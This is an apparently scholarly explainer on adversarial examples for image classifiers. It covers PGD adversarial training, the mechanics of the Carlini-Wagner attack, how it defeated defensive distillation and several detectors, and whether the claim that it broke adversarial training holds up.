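Attacks with full access do more damage than transferred ones, and PGD does more than FGSM, which is the opposite of the pattern that revealed gradient masking in single-step training. Accuracy also falls by four points on both datasets as the attack gets longer, so the figures for the training-strength attack were too high. An even longer attack might have lowered the final figures further, although Mądry and colleagues say other settings made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

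They called the CIFAR-10 result significant "but still far from satisfactory", which seems right because an attacker who may change each pixel by about 3% of its range can still fool the network on more than half of the test images.

MNIST is easier partly because its pixels are mostly close to black or white. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each had a single non-zero weight, so it compared a pixel with a threshold. If the threshold is above 0.3, raising a black pixel by 0.3 has no effect on the filter's output. The network learned these filters during adversarial training. When the researchers built such features into a network by hand without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image, so the training had produced more than the thresholds.

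### Network capacity

Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem is of little use if the worst-case loss is still high. How low that loss can go depends on how complicated a function the network can represent. For example, a straight line may separate two groups of points but cut through the squares that mark the permitted changes around each point. Separating the whole squares can require a much more complicated boundary.

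Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a very small convolutional network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and doubling its size several times. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. As the networks grew, the loss on PGD examples fell.

On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard network with a version whose layers were ten times wider:

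| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | clean images | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | clean images | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Width had a smaller effect here than the paper's emphasis on capacity would suggest. Under PGD training, widening the network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but robust accuracy by only 2.1 points. The choice of training attack made a far larger difference. Even the wide network lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy under PGD training compared with ordinary training.

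### The cost of training

Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the whole network, which takes about as much computation as a weight update. Training with K steps therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or about eight times for the CIFAR-10 recipe. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports 5,418 minutes for that recipe, nearly four days, compared with 780 minutes for ordinary training of the same network. Earlier efforts to train on multi-step examples at ImageNet scale used 53 GPUs in one case and 128 in another.

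Multi-step training takes so long that researchers remain interested in single-step training, even though it can collapse. For the same reason, developers train against short attacks and test against longer ones. Some of the training time was avoidable. For comparison, Wong and colleagues used a 69-minute PGD run that relied on general speed-ups such as lower-precision arithmetic, on a different network. Shafahi and colleagues saved time by using each backward pass to update both the images and the weights.

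### What the objective promises

Mądry and colleagues presented the min-max objective as a "concrete security guarantee", which is accurate for the objective itself. If the true worst-case loss on an image is below log 2, no attack within the perturbation set can change its label, including attacks not yet invented. The guarantee covers only that set, so for a network trained at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, it doesn't extend to larger changes or a rotated digit.

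A low training loss means only that the network does well against the changes PGD can find, which is a guarantee only if PGD finds the worst one. The loss is also an average over the training images, so it can be low while some images remain easy to attack. Good results on the training images also may not carry over to new ones.

A high loss also doesn't guarantee a wrong label, as Cevher illustrates with four classes. Suppose one permitted change to a picture of a dog gives the probabilities 49% dog and 51% cat, and another gives 26% dog, 24% cat and 25% for each of the other two classes. The first is an adversarial example with a loss of about 0.71. The second has a loss of about 1.35, but the classifier still labels it "dog". An attack that maximises the loss will select the second, so even an exact solution to the inner problem can miss an adversarial example. An attack that maximises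 the gap between the best wrong logit and the correct one would select the first.

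## How the Carlini-Wagner attack finds a small perturbation

The CW attack uses this gap between logits to search for the smallest change that gives a chosen wrong label the highest logit. Carlini and Wagner built three versions, which measure the change in L2, L0 and L-infinity distance. It helps to understand the L2 version first, because the L0 version runs it repeatedly and the L-infinity version adapts its formula.

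### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

For an image x and a target label t, the ideal attack would solve this problem:

minimise the length of δ, such that the classifier labels x + δ as t and every pixel of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

Gradient methods can't use the condition on the label directly, because the label stays constant over whole regions and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a function f that is zero or negative when the classifier outputs t and positive otherwise. They then added f to the squared distance:

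minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The constant c sets how much weight f has against the distance. Szegedy and colleagues had already minimised a sum of this kind, with the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the target label's probability) as f. Carlini and Wagner chose a different f, now known as the CW loss:

f(x′) = max( largest logit among the other classes − logit of t, −κ )

When κ is 0, f is how far the target class trails the leading class, and it is zero once the target leads. An untargeted attack instead uses the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class.

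The two-pixel classifier shows what c does. Take the image at (0.5, 0.5), labelled "bright" with a margin of 1, let the target be "dark", and ignore the limits on pixel values. The most efficient change follows the gradient, and a change of length d reduces the margin to 1 − 5d. The attack therefore minimises

d² + c · max(1 − 5d, 0)

Before the boundary, lengthening the change increases the first term at a rate of 2d and reduces the second at a rate of 5c. The rates are equal at d = 2.5c. With c = 0.04, the attack stops at d = 0.1, where the image is (0.44, 0.42) and the margin is still 0.5. The sum there is 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.03, and continuing to the boundary would increase it to 0.04. The attack has failed because the classifier still labels the image "bright", although an adversarial example exists at d = 0.2.

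When c is 0.08 or more, the reduction outweighs the added distance all the way to the boundary. Past the boundary f is zero, so going further only adds distance. For all these values of c, the attack therefore ends at (0.38, 0.34), at a distance of 0.2, which is the true minimum. The two logits are equal there, so an attacker needs a tiny further step, or a slightly positive κ, to get the label "dark".

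### Why the logit gap works best

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f on 1,000 random MNIST cases with random target labels. With the method of limiting pixel values that they later adopted, the results were:

| Objective f | Mean L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% |
| Gap between probabilities | 3.22 | 44% |
| Gap between probabilities, smoothed | 3.47 | 44% |
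| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| Logarithm of a probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| Gap between logits (the CW loss) | 3.47 | 100% |
| Gap between logits, smoothed | 3.53 | 100% |

The means include only successful attacks. The 3.22 for the probability gap therefore leaves out the 56% of cases in which the attack failed, so it doesn't show that the objective is good. Carlini and Wagner describe a threefold difference in quality between the best and worst objectives, but here cross-entropy was only about 25% worse than the CW loss.

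An attack that uses cross-entropy finds adversarial examples farther away than necessary because the loss keeps falling after the label has changed. On the toy classifier, this attack stops at the boundary only when c is 0.16. With c = 1, increasing the target's probability still lowers the total loss well past the boundary, and the attack ends at a distance of about 0.48. With the CW loss and the same c, the distance is 0.2.

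Objectives built directly on probabilities have a different problem, because softmax flattens them. Multiplying the toy classifier's logits by ten changes no labels, but it lowers the probability of "dark" at the original image to about 0.00005. The gradient of that probability is then about 5,500 times larger at the boundary than at the original image, so a value of c large enough to start the attack moving is far too large near the boundary. The gradient of the logit gap is the same at both points, so one value of c can work for the whole search.

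Real networks seem to behave similarly. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gradient they measured for a probability-based objective averaged about one millionth at the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. The best c averaged a million for the objective based on how far the target's probability falls short of 0.5.

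*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar difficulty with cross-entropy in untargeted attacks. When a network is very confident, the loss starts close to zero and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search, which makes it hard to choose a step size. Working with logits avoids this problem.

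### Keeping pixel values valid

An image file can't hold a pixel darker than 0 or brighter than 1. The CW attack enforces this with a change of variables. Instead of adjusting each pixel directly, it adjusts an unrestricted number w for each pixel and sets

x′ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ lies between 0 and 1 for any w. A pixel that is exactly black or white would need an infinite w, so the implementation stretches the range very slightly.

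The two more obvious ways to keep pixels in range each have a drawback. An attacker can clip the pixels after every step, but this interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Or the attacker can let the variables go out of range and clip them only when computing f. A variable that is far out of range then has no effect on f, so its gradient is zero and doesn't guide the optimiser back into range, even when that would help.

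In practice the choice made little difference. For the CW loss, the mean distance was 3.47 with the change of variables, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside f. These figures suggest that the well-known tanh formula, which performs the change of variables, contributes little to the attack's strength.

To minimise the sum, Carlini and Wagner used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, found equally good solutions but took longer. They ran Adam for 10,000 steps at each value of c, although in 92% of cases it came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000.

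### Searching for c

On the toy classifier, any c above 0.08 works equally well. On a deep network, a large c makes the first steps follow the direction that reduces f fastest, almost regardless of distance, and the search can then settle in a poor local minimum. Carlini and Wagner found that on MNIST the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, but values above 1 produced adversarial examples further from the original images.

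Carlini and Wagner therefore use a form of binary search to find the smallest c that works. On the toy classifier, the search might start at 0.01, which fails, and then try 0.1, which succeeds. It would next try the midpoint, 0.055, and then 0.0775, which both fail, followed by 0.08875, which succeeds, and continue to narrow the range around 0.08. Each trial is a complete run of the optimiser. The comparison of the seven objectives used 20 search steps, or up to 200,000 optimiser steps per image.

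The smallest working c does not always give the smallest distance, but in 70% of cases its distance was within 5% of the smallest found with any c, and in 98% of cases within 30%.

The search for c takes most of the attack's time. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack code, mentions fixing c as a way to speed the attack up, but this is risky because the best c varies greatly between images. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a range of about 65,000 to 1, and adversarially trained networks often needed higher values than ordinary ones. An evaluator who fixes c at a value suited to ordinary networks may therefore get many failures like the one at c = 0.04 and mistake them for robustness.

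### Restarts, confidence and rounding

Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, so the attack can also start from several random points near the original image. Carlini and Wagner drew these points from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In the first version of their paper, they report that this reduced the mean L2 distance by 12%.

The parameter κ, or confidence, controls how far the target class must lead. With κ = 1 on the toy classifier, f keeps falling until "dark" leads by 1. If c is at least 0.16, the attack ends at (0.26, 0.18), where the probability of "dark" is about 73%. The distance is 0.4 instead of 0.2, so κ should be 0 when measuring the minimum distance. Carlini and Wagner set it to 0 in their main experiments.

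A larger κ is useful for transfer attacks because an example that barely crosses one network's boundary may not cross another's. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, as Szegedy and colleagues had done. As κ increased from 0 to 20, the share of adversarial examples that transferred rose steadily to nearly 100%. Because κ is measured in logits, a network with larger logits would need a larger κ for the same effect.

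The last step is to round the pixel values, because the attack treats pixels as continuous while image files usually store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255. The toy solution (0.38, 0.34) corresponds to 96.9 and 86.7 on this scale, which round to 97 and 87. The margin at the rounded image is about +0.006, so the classifier labels it "bright" again. Lowering the first pixel to 96 restores the label "dark". Carlini and Wagner make the same kind of repair with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. Rounding was mostly not a problem for earlier attacks because their changes were much larger than one step on the 0–255 scale.

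### The L0 and L-infinity versions

The number of altered pixels changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The L0 version works by elimination instead:

1. Run the L2 attack on all the pixels that may still change.
2. Estimate how much each pixel's change contributed to lowering f, by multiplying the change by the gradient.
3. Fix the pixel that contributed least at its original value.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

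In the toy case, the L2 solution lowers a by 0.12 and b by 0.16. These changes reduce the margin by 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 and 4 × 0.16 = 0.64, so the attack fixes a, which contributes less. The next run lowers b alone by 0.25, which is enough. Fixing b too would leave nothing to change, so the result is one altered pixel. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that on larger images this greedy elimination may miss the smallest possible set of pixels. Choosing which pixel to fix by the smallest change, regardless of gradient, produced sets 1.5 times as large.

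The L-infinity distance is hard to minimise by gradient descent because it depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, a gradient step on the distance reduces only the first change. The second can then become the largest, and the search swings back and forth between them. The L-infinity version of the attack therefore penalises every change by the amount it exceeds a threshold τ, which starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with all changes below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when some change remains above τ.

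On the toy classifier, τ would fall to about 0.150 after 18 reductions, and the attack would still succeed. It would fail at the next value, 0.135, because the true minimum is 1/7, or about 0.143. The attack would return a perturbation whose largest change is between 0.143 and 0.150. Because τ falls in coarse steps, the result can be slightly above the minimum even when the optimiser works perfectly.

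Both versions choose c by starting very low and doubling it until the attack succeeds.

### Distances on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with earlier ones on ordinary networks, using 1,000 images from each dataset. FGSM ran at many budgets, and they kept the smallest that worked. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, is an L0 attack that starts with no altered pixels and adds them a pair at a time. The table gives mean distances for random target labels, with the success rate where it was below 100%:

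| Measure | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | CW | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 | JSMA (better of two variants) | 45 | 58 | did not run |
| L2 | CW | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L-infinity | CW | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L-infinity | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| L-infinity | Iterated FGSM | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |

The mean L2 distance on MNIST is 1.76 here but 3.47 in the comparison of objectives. Carlini and Wagner don't explain the difference, so it is safer to compare figures only within each set of results.

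The L0 version clearly improved on JSMA, which could not run on ImageNet because searching over every pair of pixels takes too much computation. The 410 pixels that CW changed on ImageNet are less than half a percent of the image, while 16 pixels on MNIST are about 2%.

For L2, the main alternative to CW was DeepFool, which treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest decision boundary and repeats. DeepFool is untargeted, so the fair comparison is with CW aimed at whichever wrong label is easiest to reach. On MNIST, the mean L2 distances were 1.36 for CW and 2.11 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, they were 0.17 for CW and 0.85 for DeepFool.

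CW's advantage over earlier attacks was smallest for L-infinity. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was far better than single-step FGSM but only slightly better than iterated FGSM. CW did worse than iterated FGSM against the easiest target on CIFAR-10, although Carlini and Wagner wrote that their attacks were "never worse" than earlier ones. It needed a mean change of 0.0092, while iterated FGSM needed 0.0078. Mądry and colleagues claim L-infinity robustness for networks they trained against PGD, a close relative of iterated FGSM. The results from undefended networks give little reason to expect the L-infinity version of CW to do much better than PGD against these adversarially trained ones.

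Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how close CW comes to the true minimum distance. They used a program that can prove whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance, which limited them to an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. They ran 90 targeted attacks on ten images. In the 38 L-infinity cases where the program finished, the mean distance was 0.042 for CW and 0.038 for the true minimum. The true minimum was 11.6% lower than CW's distance on average, and 30% or 40% lower in many cases.

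CW missed the minimum in these cases because gradient descent moved towards the wrong local minimum. A small initial step towards the true solution was enough to correct this, but random steps helped little. The 12% gain from random restarts in the earlier experiments may therefore depend on the network or the measure. The L2 version was not tested this way.

### Running time and faster successors

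Carlini and Wagner gave only rough ratios for running time because only some of their implementations processed images in parallel. The L2 and L-infinity versions were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, and about 10 times slower than iterated FGSM. The L0 version took 2 to 10 times as long as an optimised JSMA. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for a real attacker but far too slow to generate adversarial examples throughout training.

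Rony and colleagues later timed untargeted L2 attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. They ran CW with 9 search steps and up to 10,000 optimiser steps in each. They also ran their own attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), with 1,000 steps:

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean L2 distance | Gradients per image | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CW | 100% | 1.40 | 54,007 | 14 minutes |
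| MNIST | DeepFool | 75.4% | 1.97 | 98 | not comparable |
| MNIST | DDN | 100% | 1.42 | 1,000 | 15 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 100% | 0.154 | 36,009 | 30 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.180 | 25 | not comparable |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 100% | 0.148 | 1,000 | 48 seconds |
| ImageNet | CW | 100% | 0.469 | 21,309 | 35 hours |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.380 | 41 | not comparable |
| ImageNet | DDN | 100% | 0.362 | 1,000 | 99 minutes |

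DDN saves time by not using c. At each step, it moves the perturbation along the gradient and then rescales it to a set length. That length shrinks by 5% if the image is already adversarial and grows by 5% otherwise.

The later study's ImageNet results for DeepFool conflict with the earlier ones. Carlini and Wagner measured mean untargeted distances of 0.32 for CW and 0.91 for DeepFool on the same type of network. In the later study, DeepFool had a lower mean distance than CW. That mean leaves out DeepFool's failures, but its median was lower too, so the omission doesn't fully explain the result. The two studies used different implementations, so published distances for an attack seem to depend partly on the implementation.

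Shortening the CW attack to save time makes its perturbations much larger. With a single fixed c and at most 100 steps, their mean size on ImageNet rose from 0.469 to 0.986, even though Rony and colleagues had tuned c and the step size for each dataset.

CW is no longer the strongest minimum-distance attack for a given amount of computation. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea of an adjustable length to all four measures. Its attack found smaller changes than existing L0, L1 and L-infinity attacks, and changes about as small as those found by the best L2 attacks.

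*AttackBench* gave every attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and scored it against the smallest change that any attack had found. A score of 100% means matching that change on every image. On five CIFAR-10 networks, four of them with defences, DDN led the L2 ranking with 92.9%, and CW was not in the top five. The L-infinity version of CW scored 62.5%, about the same as FGSM with a search over budgets, while iterated FGSM scored 94.6%. CW normally uses far more than 2,000 passes, so these results show that a short CW run is a weak test, particularly under L-infinity, but not how CW performs at full length.

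### Why CW normally succeeds on every image

The CW objective penalizes large changes but does not forbid them. The search raises c until the benefit of misclassification outweighs the penalty. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful regardless of the size of the change, and all three versions succeeded on 100% of images on all three datasets.

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack succeeds less often when it stops too early. When Rony and colleagues limited CW to 100 steps with a fixed c on MNIST, its success rate against the hardest target label for each image fell to 31.7%, while the full attack succeeded every time on the same network.

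Rony and colleagues also ran the full untargeted attack on two undefended networks. It found an adversarial example for every image on both, but the changes were generally much larger on MNIST. When the researchers counted only changes with an L2 length of up to 1.5, the MNIST network still classified 42.1% of the images correctly. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.5, the network classified only 0.2% correctly.

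## What Carlini and Wagner broke, and the claim about adversarial training

Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to test defensive distillation, one of the most promising defences of 2016. In 2017 they used the attack, often in adapted form, against thirteen more defences and defeated nearly all of them. Adversarial training was not one of these fourteen defences.

### How defensive distillation works

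Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a small one. The small network learns from the large network's output probabilities instead of the usual labels. These "soft" labels carry extra information. For one handwritten 7, they might give 80% to "seven" and 20% to "one".

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues turned this into a defence. They kept the two networks the same size and added a temperature T, by which softmax divides every logit z:

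probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature pulls the probabilities towards equality. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a first network on the usual labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities, still at the high temperature.
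4. Set the temperature back to 1 when using the second network.

The soft labels were meant to reduce overfitting, and with it the "blind spots" where, on one theory, adversarial examples lie.

The defence did very well in early tests. Carlini and Wagner report that on MNIST, the success rate of JSMA, the pixel-by-pixel attack by Papernot's own group, fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. Papernot and McDaniel give slightly different figures, 97% without the defence and 0.45% with it. They also tested FGSM at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and its success rate fell from 88.03% to less than 1.5%.

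### Why the earlier attacks failed

During training, softmax divides the logits by T, so the second network learns to make them about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this by adding up the absolute values of the logits for each image. The total averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at a temperature of 100. When the temperature returns to 1, softmax no longer shrinks these large logits, so it gives almost all the probability to one class.

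The two-pixel classifier shows the effect on an attacker. Multiplying its logits by 100 raises the margin at (0.5, 0.5) from 1 to 100 and lowers the probability of "dark" to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The gradient of the loss for the correct label is proportional to this probability, and 32-bit arithmetic will typically round it to zero. When this happens, an attack that follows the gradient can't change the input. This is a very pure case of gradient masking, because the boundary between "bright" and "dark" hasn't moved and the nearest adversarial example is still at an L2 distance of 0.2.

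According to Carlini and Wagner, DeepFool, the search that Szegedy and colleagues used and the version of JSMA that works on probabilities all failed because of vanishing gradients. They found that an attacker can repair Szegedy's search with either of two simple changes, dividing the logits by T before computing the loss or replacing the loss with the gap between logits. On the enlarged toy classifier, the gap has a gradient of 300 for pixel a and 400 for pixel b, and the CW attack reaches the same adversarial example as before with c one hundred times smaller.

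Other failures are less well understood. A second version of JSMA works on logits, so its gradients don't vanish, but it still failed. Carlini and Wagner point out that this version gives every logit equal importance. It would reject a pixel change that raised the target class by 10 if the change also raised a very unlikely class by 15. They argue that larger logits make this worse. That can't be the full explanation, because multiplying every logit by the same number wouldn't change which pixels the attack chooses. They also say they cannot explain why FGSM kept failing after they divided the logits by T.

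Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, argue that attackers never needed a method as complex as CW, because a targeted version of FGSM, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label, was enough in their experiments. The enlarged toy classifier shows why this is plausible: the gradient of the loss for "dark" is proportional to the probability of "bright", which is almost exactly 1, so the gradient doesn't vanish. Their result conflicts with Carlini and Wagner's report that every earlier attack failed, possibly because the two groups implemented the attacks differently.

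Katzir and Elovici also conclude that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks. This holds only for attacks that follow the loss for the correct label. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can run a targeted attack on each one and keep the result closest to the original input. When Carlini and Wagner did this on distilled MNIST networks, they succeeded every time, at a mean L2 distance of 1.7.

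### The break of defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner distilled networks at a temperature of 100, which earlier work had found most effective, and attacked them with all three versions of CW. Each version succeeded on 100% of images. The informative comparison is between the mean distances, here for random target labels:

| Measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
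|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds "almost no value". This is a fair summary of the MNIST results but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the mean L2 and L-infinity distances both rose by about 80%. Still, they rose from a very low base, and even the higher L-infinity distance of 0.023 is only about six steps on the 0–255 scale, less than the budget of 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues later used for adversarial training.

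The protection was supposed to come from the temperature, so Carlini and Wagner also distilled MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell as the temperature rose, as in the original work. But the mean distance found by the L2 version of CW had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). At least on MNIST, then, a higher temperature did not move the adversarial examples any further away.

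A transfer attack broke the defence a second time. Adversarial examples made on an undefended MNIST network also fooled a distilled one, and the transfer rate reached 100% when κ, the margin by which the target class must lead, was 40. Transfer between two undefended networks reached 100% at κ = 20. The attack never uses the distilled network's gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

### The ten detectors

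After several attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker unaware of the detector, one with full knowledge of it, and one who knew how the defender had trained it but didn't have its parameters. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the unaware attacker.

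Two of the schemes resemble adversarial training because they train on adversarial examples. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues trained an ordinary network, made an adversarial example from each training image, and assigned these examples to an extra class. They then trained a new network on the enlarged dataset. Zhitao Gong and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to tell clean images from adversarial ones.

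Both schemes looked strong on MNIST when the attacker did not account for them. Grosse's detected 98.5% of CW examples made against the original network, and Gong's detected 98%. On CIFAR-10, where neither group had claimed robustness, a 70% detection rate came with false alarms on 40% of clean images.

An attacker with full knowledge can run CW directly on Grosse's network, because the extra class is just one more label to avoid. As described earlier, this succeeded every time and the mean distance was only 10% greater than without the defence. For Gong's scheme, Carlini and Wagner joined the classifier and detector into one function, with an extra logit equal to

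(detector's score + 1) × largest class logit

The detector flags an image when its score is positive. If the class logits are 4 and 3, a score of 0.5 makes the extra logit 6, so the extra class wins and the attack has to continue. A score of −0.5 makes the extra logit 2, and the image passes as clean. This function suits CW because it is mostly linear, and CW needs an objective whose size doesn't vary wildly. The attack succeeded on every image at a mean L2 distance of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network.

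To test the attacker with limited knowledge, Carlini and Wagner trained two networks with Grosse's defence on separate halves of MNIST, attacked the first and tried the resulting adversarial examples on the second. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, at a mean distance of 5.3. Without the defence, the success rate was the same and the mean distance was 5.1. The defence therefore increased the distance far less than lack of access to the network did.

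Some of the other detectors held up better against attacks designed for them:

| Detector | What it checks | Change in mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Inner-layer network | values inside the classifier | CIFAR-10: 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Kernel density | whether those values resemble the predicted class's training images | MNIST: 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Dropout | whether the output varies when parts of the network switch off at random | MNIST: 2.05 to 3.68; CIFAR-10: about five times larger, at 1.1 |
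| Mean blur | the label of a blurred copy | no increase |

The kernel density detector was useless on CIFAR-10, where it rated 80% of adversarial examples as more typical of their class than the original images. Another scheme worked on MNIST only because the border pixels of clean digits are nearly always exactly zero, while CW changes them slightly. A third compressed each image to 25 numbers before classifying it, which made one network nearly three times harder to attack, but that network was still easier to attack than almost any undefended convolutional network.

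For Carlini and Wagner, a success rate near 100% was not enough to call a defence completely broken. Their first adapted attack on the dropout defence failed. The detector still caught 60% of the examples, because its score depended on probabilities and no single value of c suited it. They then summed the CW loss over many copies of the network, each with different random parts switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. They still called dropout the only defence of the ten that was "not completely broken", because of the extra distance the attack needed.

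### How such a detector differs from adversarial training

Carlini and Wagner discuss Grosse's and Gong's schemes under the heading "Adversarial Retraining" and call Grosse's a variant of that method. A hurried reader could easily conclude that they had broken adversarial training. This may be one source of the claim, although there is no direct evidence that anyone misread the paper this way.

Grosse's scheme puts adversarial examples in an extra class instead of giving them their correct labels. It also generates them only once, against a network that it then discards, while adversarial training keeps generating new ones against the current weights.

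The toy classifier shows why new examples matter. The closest adversarial example to (0.5, 0.5) is at (0.38, 0.34). Suppose a detector learns to flag everything within 0.04 of that point. The attacker can move along the boundary to (0.34, 0.37), just outside the flagged area, which increases the distance from the original image by only 3%, from 0.2 to 0.206. Adversarial training would try to move the boundary so that the classifier labels (0.38, 0.34) "bright", and would then look for the next weak point. This may not succeed, but the failure of a detector trained on old examples is little evidence of whether it would.

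*Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, published in 2020, describes an experiment closer to adversarial training in one respect, because the retrained network learned the correct labels. After retraining on the original data and 50,000 CW images, the network correctly classified 90.8% of a separate set of 10,000 CW images, but a new CW attack with access to its gradients fooled it again. However, the network trained on a fixed set of examples, and a minimum-distance attack with no limit on distance should succeed against any classifier. The result shows that retraining once on old examples is a poor defence, but it doesn't show that continual adversarial training is also a poor one.

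### MagNet, "Efficient Defenses" and APE-GAN

Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke three more defences in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. MagNet uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce typical images. It rejects images that they reproduce badly and classifies the reproductions of the rest. APE-GAN also cleans images before classification, using a network trained on FGSM examples. "Efficient Defenses" trains the classifier on images with random noise and limits the output of its internal units to between 0 and 1.

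MagNet's designers claimed robustness only against attackers who don't know the parameters of the autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner kept to this threat model. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, made examples that got past all of them, and tried these on the real defence. Against the other two, they ran the L2 version of CW with full access. The mean distances were:

| Defence | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, defended | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, defended |
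|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 1.64 | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| "Efficient Defenses" | 2.04 | 2.58 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| APE-GAN | 2.04 | 2.17 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

The attack succeeded on 99% of images against MagNet on MNIST and on 100% in every other case. The defences increased the distance by between 6% (APE-GAN on MNIST) and 67% (APE-GAN on CIFAR-10), though Carlini and Wagner describe the increase as roughly 30% for all three.

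"Efficient Defenses" resembles adversarial training, since it trains on altered images with their correct labels, but it alters them at random. Carlini and Wagner contrasted its small gain with that of adversarial retraining. Citing Mądry and colleagues, they said retraining increases distortion "by a significantly larger amount". They gave no figure, but this is a direct, favourable remark about PGD training from the inventors of the CW attack.

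### Where the claim might come from

The 2016 paper contains no experiment on adversarial training. Carlini and Wagner wrote in the introduction that many early defences "failed or provided only marginal robustness improvements", and two of the four papers they cited there are about forms of adversarial training. They mentioned adversarial training again when discussing running time, because a fast attack could generate examples during training. They could not have tested the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, which appeared the following year.

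Carlini (2018) gives a fuller list in his dissertation, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses*, where he claims to have broken 14 defences. The chapter on breaking defences covers distillation, MagNet, "Efficient Defenses", APE-GAN and ten detectors, which adds up to 14 if each detector counts separately.

Surveys from the period credit the attack with much the same breaks. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that distillation "almost completely fails" against CW. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits Carlini and Wagner with bypassing ten detection methods. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the attacks succeeded against distillation 100% of the time. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, warn that later work had already defeated many of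 the defences they review, but describe PGD training as one of the most effective so far.

A search found no survey that calls adversarial training "fully broken" by CW, and therefore no experiment cited for that claim. The search was small, so such a survey may well exist.

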